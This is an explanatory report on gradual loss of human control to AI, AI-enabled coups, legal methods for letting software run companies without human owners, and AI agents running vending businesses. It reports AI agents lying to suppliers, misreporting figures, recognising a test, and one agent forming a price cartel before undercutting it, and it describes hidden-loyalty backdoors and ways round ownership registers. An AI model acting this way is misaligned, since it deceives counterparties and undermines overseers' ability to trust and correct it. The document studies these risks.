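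In the milder of two possible outcomes, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even as the economy grows. Expectations can speed up the change. A student who believes that software will soon do accountancy won't train as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to buy the software.

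States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. They contrast these countries with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil and so need less from their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI-run companies might come to resemble a rentier state. Its elections could continue while ministers relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

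A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed human minds to survive, so an ideology that destroyed all its followers would die out with them. If AI systems also create ideas and pass them on, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its remarks online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then easily take on the same personality. The example gives the argument some support, but people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming.

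Loss of human control in one system can lead to losses in others. Suppose trucking companies replace their drivers with software. They spend part of the savings on lobbying for looser safety rules and on advertising that presents human drivers as dangerous. Public opinion shifts, parliament changes the rules, more drivers lose their jobs, and the drivers' union has fewer members to fight the next change. Every company involved is following ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

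### Taxes, votes and resistance

The state could respond by taxing AI-run companies and giving people the money. This would help with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shift the problem to the relationship between citizens and the state. Paying taxes gives citizens leverage over their government. If they lived on its payments instead, they would lose that leverage and the government would gain leverage over them. They would depend completely on the state's goodwill at a time when it had less need of their support.

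*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison with rentier states but still favours a tax on AI, and argues that legislatures must pass it before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. The paper overstates its evidence by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. Saudis are fairly well off but have almost no political power. Norway also lives partly on oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any, and it still is. These cases suggest that the outcome depends on whether people have strong political institutions before the new money arrives. That fits the paper's advice to act early, but it weakens the idea that governments neglect citizens whenever they don't need their taxes.

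Voters could also tell their governments to restrain the companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of human-owned corporation run by AI agents, and addresses the objection that such corporations would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. It answers that the protection has to be political, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong answer for the near future. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes have less influence when officials, police and news sources no longer depend on voters. They recommend some of the same rules, including compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI may own, but expect them to work mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get around a rule if it costs them more money, and a country that applies it alone may fall behind its rivals.

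*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns the dispute about law into a formal model of whether an arrangement that benefits both humans and AI can last when the AI becomes far more capable. In the model, the law protects humans only while the penalty it can impose on the AI stays large compared with what the AI can produce. A $1 million fine deters a corner shop but barely affects a company that makes that much every minute. According to the paper, laws would still protect humans if they continued to bind the AI after humans had lost their leverage. In a more hopeful case in the model, human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, and people can still benefit even if the AI's concern for them is imperfect.

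Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the whole approach leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

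Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls its technology companies. Countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, so they could learn from each other's mistakes. Christiano, however, expects that a country that slowed its adoption of AI would soon fall behind economically and militarily. This too depends on how much an economy loses by keeping humans in charge, which is unknown.

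His criticism is good, but his examples give it only limited support. As he acknowledges, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues do mention unrest, and they suggest that a state with enough AI could predict protests and shut them down early. Jedlička expects another obstacle to resistance, a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the technology because their jobs and investments depend on it. Resistance makes a smooth transition to AI control less likely, but it's unclear which side would win. It might even lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

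### Whether people could take control back

Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that he thinks delegation to AI stops being easy to undo at a large enough scale. A company can cancel a software subscription, but he imagined people who had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workforce could stop them from changing course. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would also oppose the change.

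Harari argues that withdrawing AI could also become ruinous long before any AI system was able to resist. Control could then pass to AI without anyone seizing it. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), each gain in efficiency makes people more dependent on AI. Similarly, a country that removed AI from its armed forces could lose to one that kept it.

Dependence on AI does not by itself make a loss of control permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who are still alive are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important decisions and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. A hospital that lets software plan its operations has not reached that point if its doctors could still plan them next month. It comes closer when the last people who know how to do so retire. On this view, a ministry could protect itself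 by training staff in the old procedures and occasionally running a department without the software, although that would cost money every year and show no obvious benefit.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether people need to control AI systems at all. Under its framework, people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the software. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, for example, but they choose where they go. The comparison works only while passengers have other airlines, working courts and a regulator that can ground the fleet. Keeping control this way would therefore depend on the institutions around the software, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

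### AI-enabled coups

Unlike the theories above, in which humans as a whole lose influence, an AI-enabled coup would let a few humans take power from the rest. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and technicians to obey them. If AI systems can do those jobs, a plotter no longer needs these people's agreement.

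Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to take power. A head of government or of a company could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the law or the institution. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but serve one person at a critical moment. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems much stronger than anyone else's and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before others can respond.

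Hidden loyalty is perhaps the hardest of these to guard against. Suppose a defence ministry buys command software that the contractor's owner has secretly trained to obey him. The generals test it and use it for five years without trouble. Then the owner stages a coup, and the software follows his orders instead of theirs. If the AI the ministry used to check the software came from the same contractor, the generals would have had no independent way of finding out.

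Obedient AI would not protect against an illegal seizure of power, since it would also obey the people attempting it. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, if AI remains a tool, the people who control it replace it as the other party, and everyone else's welfare depends on how much those people care about them. An AI system that refused to help with such a seizure would be safer, but whoever controls its training could remove the refusal, so the protection depends on how well outsiders inspect the training.

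A coup using AI also faces practical obstacles. Today's armies consist mostly of people, so plotters with a capable AI system would still need soldiers to seize places such as television stations. The danger would grow as governments bought armed machines, but this takes years and shows up in budgets. Exclusive access to powerful AI may also not last long if several companies have systems of similar strength. A coup without soldiers is easier to imagine when a leader already holds office and uses AI to run the ministries after the officials resign.

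A coup could also end with AI in control. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and secrets, and they couldn't easily use human staff to check the systems, since they would be trying to replace those staff. If the systems were less loyal than they seemed, the plotters would have removed the main obstacle to an AI takeover. Rules that stop a few people from commanding an automated army would therefore also offer some protection against AI taking control.

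### What theory can establish without data

Reasoning of this kind can establish conditional claims, some of them useful. If AI-run companies grow faster than the rest for long enough and nobody takes money out, they will end up with most of the capital. If a state no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service, it loses one of its reasons for treating them well. One clear story, such as that of the board that cancels its Monday meetings, is enough to refute the view that humans could lose control only through disobedient machines.

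These theories can't establish how likely AI is to gain control. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who put an additional 50% on the chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is one researcher's judgement, and the production web scenario gives no basis for choosing between 50% and 5%. The formal models show which quantities matter, such as the cost of checking an agent or the growth of human productivity, but not how large they are. Scenarios with many steps also tend to persuade people more than they should, because a vivid story makes each step feel likely, even though all the steps together are less likely than any one of them.

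*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early evidence from ordinary use of AI. It studies how people use language models and looks for "situational disempowerment", in which using AI leaves a person less able to act on their own values. It suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work expresses human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. This is far from a permanent loss of control, as the paper acknowledges, and someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice can still stop using it.

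Better tests would look at whole markets and governments. Kulveit and colleagues propose that statisticians measure AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the money AI spends unsupervised, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes. The last would be hard to measure, because records may not distinguish a manager who reads AI's proposals from one who approves them all unread. A simpler test, comparing companies that keep human reviewers with companies that drop them, might do more to settle the argument about competition. If the companies with reviewers stay competitive, the second step of the production web scenario fails, but if they steadily lose customers, the case for rules that bind every company becomes much stronger.

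## How software can control a company under existing law

The law already lets a human owner have software run a company. The owner of an LLC can write into its operating agreement that the company will buy, sell and hire as a program directs, and can end the arrangement at any time by rewriting the agreement. Such a company is at level 2 or 3 of the control scale, depending on how closely the owner watches it.

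In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the owner can also leave. The company would then keep following the program, and no human inside it could change its rules. Bayern first published the idea in 2014, and other lawyers have since disputed whether American statutes allow it and what would follow if they do.

### An LLC without members

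The owners of an LLC are its members. Bayern's original method has four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement under which the company acts as a program determines.
3. She transfers the program, and any computers it needs, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Quayside is an imaginary company that rents disk space from large providers and resells it to small businesses. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues) uses a similar storage service as an example, because a fairly simple program could run one. Quayside's founder puts $200,000 in its bank account, follows the four steps and leaves.

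Lawyers disagree mostly about the last step. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change or remove this rule. His best evidence is that the model statute's list of dissolution rules that owners cannot change omits the 90-day rule. New York allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets a founder create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

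Even if Bayern is wrong about the 90 days, Quayside would not cease to exist on day 91. Dissolution only starts a period of winding up, in which a company collects what it is owed, pays its creditors and closes. This can take years, during which the company can still sue and be sued. Bayern suggests that a program could control a company during this period too. That may be right, but a company that is only allowed to close down is of little use to someone who wants it to run indefinitely.

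### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's 2016 essay *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* describes, in a note, a second method that avoids leaving a company without members. The founder creates two LLCs with operating agreements that put the same program in charge of both. She makes each company a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies.

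On paper, A could now vote to take B away from the program. But A acts only as the program directs, so the program would have to direct that vote. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, finds the memberless LLC questionable but accepts that this version works. He thinks the result is dangerous.

A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. At least 990 of them must agree to any new decision, and the founder pays 20 to promise that they will always vote no. A simpler version needs only four people who want the program to stay in charge. They agree that they can interfere with it only by unanimous vote, and they sign separate contracts promising not to interfere.

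These arrangements are weaker than they look, because the four could all agree to break their promises if the company had $10 million in the bank. But courts have long accepted supermajority rules in LLCs, and they rarely dissolve a company just because its members are deadlocked. A judge would therefore find it hard to object to the voting rules alone.

A dishonest founder could avoid these steps by naming a member who doesn't exist. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to suspect the deception and then prove it.

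### What happens to the company's money

Suppose Quayside's founder has used the two-company method, and the program orders $4,000 of disk space a month from a data centre. American agency law treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the contract is between the data centre and Quayside. The data centre doesn't need to see the operating agreement and may never learn that no human approved the order. If Quayside doesn't pay, the data centre can sue and, if it wins, collect from Quayside's bank account.

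Bank accounts are a harder problem because, since 2018, a US rule has generally required banks to identify a human who controls a company when the company opens an account. The founder can truthfully give her own name if she opens the account before she leaves. After she leaves, the bank's records will name somebody who no longer controls the money, and the bank may close the account the next time it checks carefully.

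Next, a customer loses valuable files and sues Quayside for $300,000. If nobody answers the claim, the customer wins by default. Bayern suggests that the program could be smart enough to hire a lawyer, or that the founder could put one on retainer in advance, with the power only to defend the company. If the customer wins, she can take the $200,000 in the company's account. She normally can't collect the other $100,000 from the founder, who had limited liability as a member. The same is true of an ordinary LLC that has run out of money, but there a judge could question the owners and punish them for hiding assets.

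Two years later, the founder learns that the program has started selling customers' files. She wants to change the rules but has no vote because she is no longer a member. The other company could vote for the change, but it follows the same program. If she had foreseen the problem, she could have used the operating agreement to give an outsider the power to stop the program.

A member can ordinarily ask a court to dissolve an LLC that can no longer work as its agreement intended, but Quayside has no human member to do so. The founder can still go to the police, and the courts, the bank and the data centre can all still stop the company. No human inside Quayside can veto its decisions any longer, but it is well short of level 4 because people outside can still stop it.

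### Whether courts would accept the result

The main critic of Bayern's legal argument is Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer relies heavily on the statutory definition of an LLC, which in New York is "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer argues that a company that has lost its last member no longer fits this definition and so is no longer an LLC. He also points out that the statutes refer throughout to members and managers who run the company, which suggests that legislators expected an LLC to have people in it.

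Bayern replies that a definition can't override specific rules elsewhere in the same statute. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section lets an LLC exist for a time without members. If the definition doesn't rule out 180 days without members, he argues, a court can't use it to decide how many days would be too many. He also points to "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers create without members and keep until a client needs one.

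This is a good answer to the claim that an LLC can never be without members, but a less convincing argument that it can stay without them forever. A shelf company is meant to get an owner, and New York's 180 days seem to be time for finding a new one. Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one that software runs, but he says that Scherer's technical arguments don't distinguish between them.

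Scherer also objects, more broadly, that judges would refuse to read the statutes in a way that produces an absurd result. Bayern answers with the example of a robot that uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner and go to court. Bayern asks which of their rights the company has violated and what a judge could sensibly order. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair to the company. Many businesses would also have completed thousands of transactions before anybody objected.

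A judge could instead leave the sale alone and order the company to wind up, sell the house and pay its debts. It might be unclear who should get any money left over, since the company has no human owner, but courts have dealt with ownerless property before. So even if a court would hesitate to undo past deals, as Bayern's example shows, it might still stop the company from making new ones.

His argument about where to draw the line is stronger. If a court forbade companies without members, a founder could keep one member who had signed a contract never to interfere, or 1,000 members who could act only unanimously. The court would then have to explain why those companies were lawful even though their members had no more influence than members who had left. Scherer seems to accept that some of these workarounds would work in practice, so the two men disagree less about whether software could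 control an LLC than about whether it could control one with no members on paper.

German lawyers have debated since 1915 whether a limited company can exist without members. A company can lose its only member by accident, for example if he dies and leaves his shares to the company itself. Bayern and colleagues report that most German lawyers think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their reasons is that it has nobody to make decisions. Capable software would weaken that reason, but not the view that a company, as an association of members, must have at least one.

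### Rules that require human directors

Most large American businesses are corporations, which the law generally requires to have a board of directors. Under section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. More than half of US states follow a model statute that likewise requires a board to consist of "one or more individuals". In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person".

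Bayern took such rules to mean that software alone could not run a corporation. LoPucki disagrees, at least about Delaware. Under section 141(a), a board manages the corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate. If a corporation has no board, he argues, there are no seats that a human has to fill. He tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate says that it has no board and is managed by an LLC. Delaware registered the company, accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed it in good standing in August 2017.

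Registration is weak evidence that the arrangement is lawful, because an official who accepts a form and a fee has not decided what would happen if a creditor challenged the company's right to act. The plan for a Delaware "artificial intelligence company" also suggests that its backers would rather have explicit permission than rely on an exception in section 141(a).

LoPucki also surveyed company forms outside the United States and picked the one most open to control by software in each of eight jurisdictions. The table gives his findings as of 2018, so some of the rules may have changed since.

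| Company form | Humans required | Can two companies own each other? | Who receives owners' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Weak prohibition | The public |
| UK company | One director | No | The public |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | Yes | The government (founders only) |
| German GmbH | One director | Yes | The public |
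| Japanese LLC | One representative | Yes | The government |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes | The government |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | No | The public |

All eight require members or shareholders, but those can be other companies. In most of the places that require a human, LoPucki thinks the human can be a mere agent who carries out the program's instructions. Switzerland and China are exceptions because their laws give the human some real duties of management or supervision. He suggests that in the UK a founder could appoint two companies as directors to outvote the human director.

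People who will sign whatever they are sent are easy to find. "Nominee" directors lend their names to companies for a fee, and LoPucki cites a newspaper investigation that found two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. Under a typical contract, the nominee agrees to act only on the client's written instructions and to resign on request. The law requires directors to act in the company's interests, but nobody can seriously consider the interests of 4,000 companies. A program that controlled the shares could hire such a director and replace anyone who refused an instruction.

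A human-director rule therefore can't guarantee that a human decides anything, and a company that complies with it may be at level 3. The rule is still useful because prosecutors can find and punish a human director, so a nominee who would sign a lease without reading it might refuse to sign an order for explosives.

A possible compromise would let software manage only private firms that are not corporations, such as LLCs and partnerships. Investors in a private firm can read its agreement before they put money in, whereas people who buy shares on a stock exchange depend much more on directors and disclosure rules. But this would do little for outsiders, such as a cyclist hit by a company's delivery van, because they don't review a company's governing documents before it harms them, whatever type of company it is.

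The compromise would not stop software from controlling large corporations either. In LoPucki's example, a software-run entity owns 51% of a private equity firm, which controls a company listed on the stock market. US law requires anyone with more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose the holding. The entity would have to report its own name, and investigators would probably wonder why no human appeared behind it. It could hire nominees to avoid suspicion, but then it would have to lie about who controlled the votes, which is securities fraud.

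### Why one permissive state may be enough

Courts in the United States normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, which include who its members are and how they vote. Under this principle, as the Supreme Court described it in 1982, "only one State should have the authority" over such matters. A California court deciding whether a Virginia LLC could exist without members would therefore apply Virginia law. Bayern concludes that if even one state permits LLCs without members, a founder can form one there and do business in the other states.

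Under the rule, the company must still follow other states' laws on fraud, tax and safety. States can also make exceptions to the rule. California applies some of its own company law to firms that operate mainly there, and any state can set conditions on outside companies that want to do business in it, as long as the conditions don't interfere with interstate commerce. Bayern's conclusion therefore depends on other states continuing to defer, and they might stop if software-run companies caused enough trouble.

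LoPucki places this rule within a larger problem. He thinks that four features of company law make people vulnerable to what he calls algorithmic entities:

1. Software can lawfully have sole control of most types of legal entity in most countries, not only of American LLCs.
2. An entity can quickly change the law that governs it by moving its registration.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot find out who controls the entities they register.
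4. Governments compete to sell registrations, and because entities can move so easily, hardly any government could regulate software control on its own.

A company can change where it is registered without physically moving. If Delaware planned to ban companies like Quayside, the program could form a new company in the Cayman Islands, sell Quayside's assets to it and dissolve Quayside. Many places also let a company merge into a foreign company or convert directly into one. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed neither. However, a court can seize any money and servers within its reach, so a change of registration would protect Quayside only if its assets moved too.

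Governments have a financial reason to leave company law as it is. In the mid-2000s, fees from companies made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. If the state scrutinized companies more closely, some would register elsewhere. The risk of losing that revenue is probably a bigger obstacle to regulation than any gap in the LLC statutes, which a legislature could close quickly if it wanted to.

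LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because they have no body to imprison. Bayern had seen little new danger in them, because a program can already do nearly all the same things through one willing human. LoPucki answers that even a very bad human will usually refuse to do some things, that police can threaten a human with prison, and that a program can copy itself into new companies within hours. His point about copying is the most persuasive, because a court order against one company would not stop the others. His claim that a program would be more ruthless than a human depends on how people build and train it, and an AI system that refused to break the law could be a better manager than some humans.

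### Ownership registers

Governments could look for companies like Quayside by making every company name its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. International standards against money laundering already call for this, on the assumption that every company has such a person. A company controlled by software would have to either admit that it had none or give a false name. LoPucki thinks forcing this choice would help investigators, who report that people posing as owners usually confess when police question them.

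When he wrote, a bill to collect this information in the United States had been before Congress for nine years, and he gave it little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. From 2024, it required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, so that only foreign companies that register to do business there have to report. As long as that exemption lasts, the founder of Quayside could set it up in Delaware without reporting any owner to the federal government.

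Rules requiring firms to identify their customers may not produce much information in practice. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Under international standards, these firms should check their customers' identity. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. A register that relied on these firms would miss many ordinary criminals, so it would probably miss software too.

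An accurate register would also reveal less about who controls a company than about who owns it. Suppose Quayside's founder had stayed on as its only member and approved whatever the program proposed. The register would correctly list her as the owner, but an investigator would need the company's internal records to find out whether she ever refused a proposal.

### Laws for organisations that run on code

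Some legislatures have passed laws for companies that software helps to govern. In 2018, Vermont created a type of LLC that can be governed "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Wyoming passed a statute in 2021 that lets a DAO register as an LLC. As first passed, it allowed the founders to choose management by software, provided the software could be updated. The Marshall Islands opened its own LLC law to DAOs in 2022. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) writes that several American states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code.

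Bayern argues that courts should not find his method absurd, because the Vermont statute is evidence that legislators want to give software more authority. The statute is some evidence of this, but a DAO's program may only carry out what its human members have voted for. Permitting that kind of program doesn't show that legislators would accept one that makes the decisions itself. Wyoming's condition about updates is evidence against Bayern's view, since it kept open a means of changing the rules, though whether a human could use it would depend on who had the authority to make an update. Other legislatures have moved to bar AI personhood, while Argentina's bill would allow AI-run companies but require a human administrator.

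### How far an untested argument can be trusted

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no ruling on an LLC that software kept running after its last member left. The cases it does cite concern matters such as deadlocked members and dissolved corporations, and Bayern expected many questions to stay open until LLCs of this kind existed. A slightly closer case came in 2023, when a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which had failed to answer a regulator's lawsuit. The case shows that a court can allow a regulator to sue such an organisation, and can rule against it if it does not respond. It did not test Bayern's argument, because Ooki DAO had never registered as an LLC and its human token holders voted on its affairs.

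Even without a court ruling, a close reading of the statutes shows that the law does not require a human to approve every contract a company makes, contrary to common belief. It can also help legislators find loopholes, since a ban on memberless LLCs would achieve little if two LLCs could own each other. But it can't establish what a judge would do with a company that had cheated its customers, because judges choose between plausible readings partly by their consequences. Bayern himself says he would not defend a literal reading that led to bad results.

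A founder doesn't need to win this argument before she starts. Companies operate on the assumption that they are valid, and Quayside could trade for years before anybody had a reason to challenge its validity. Until then, its survival would depend more on whether its bank kept the account open and its program could keep customers than on a judge's view of section 701.

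## Experiments in which AI runs a business

An ownerless company like Quayside could survive only if its program kept customers and paid its bills. Since early 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do this, mostly by having them run vending machines. The first agents lost money selling snacks in an office. The best ones now turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a simulated year, although several of them lie to suppliers. Agents that run real shops still depend on people for much of the work.

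### Project Vend

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The instructions, some of which appear in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, told the agent that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius, as Anthropic nicknamed the agent, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler.

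Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous substances, but it lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic showed the shop's value only as a chart, in which the steepest drop follows a large purchase of cubes.

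Claudius's strangest failure began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when staff objected it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal after inventing a meeting at which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what had triggered it. The company warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for the same reason at the same time, which would matter much more if they ran a large part of the economy.

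Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the experiment's second phase, describes a business that did better than in the first. Anthropic replaced the model behind Claudius with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now track its customers, see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It expanded to two vending machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a mundane requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. As a result, it charged higher prices and made more realistic promises.

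Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. It denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25, an error of more than $60. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash helped little because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. This is a bad sign for any company that hopes to supervise an AI agent with another copy of the same model.

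Employees also found ways to trick the improved shop. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until somebody told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius then announced that a man named Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Cash back in charge. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

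Project Vend was at level 2 of the control scale, where AI decides and humans review. Humans did not approve each price or discount in advance, but in the second phase Claudius had no way to pay suppliers and had to ask a human before every purchase. The people around it were also unusual, because Andon Labs' staff wanted the experiment to continue and many customers wanted to see it fail in an amusing way. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines managed by AI, all in the offices of AI companies or companies close to the field. In a railway station, fewer customers would try to trick the AI, but nobody would be there to tell it about laws such as the Onion Futures Act.

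### A simulated year of trading

Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, had already built a simulated version of this business, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to test whether a model can keep doing an easy job for a long time. Emailing a supplier or setting a price takes little skill, but early models often did worse as a run went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current test, gives an agent one simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. It looks for wholesalers online, orders by email and moves goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages,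 and the score is the agent's final bank balance.

Scores have risen fast. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. By 24 September 2026, when Andon Labs published *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol held the top two places, with averages of $15,515 and $14,428. Scores can also vary widely within one family of models. Grok 4.3 lost most of its starting money and finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. Newer models don't always earn more, though. Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

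Even the best result is far below what the simulated market allows. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's average. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring a person's score on the test, so it doesn't show that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat Astra. Andon Labs also finds that the record has risen by roughly $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in almost five years, but there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

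Some models may also score badly because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper during its run, including that every product has a fixed sensitivity to price. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, treated complaints as exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It bargained weakly, missed the wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly right, since the published rules do mention suppliers who cheat or close. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than usual of how it would run a real machine, where the supplier's bankruptcy would just be bad luck.

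Inside the simulation, the agent works at level 3 or beyond, because its instructions say that the company will give it no help and nobody reviews its orders. But it controls nothing outside the simulation, and the people running the test can stop it at any time. Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can trade without supervision, but not whether people could take a business back from an agent that was trading well.

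### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The company reads the agents' emails, notes and written reasoning to see what they do under that pressure. It also runs an arena in which several agents run vending machines at the same site and can email each other, but each is scored on its own money.

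The business magazine Inc. Russia describes an arena contest from July 2026 between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Sol suggested that nobody sell a bottle of water, which cost the agents $1.50, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on any.

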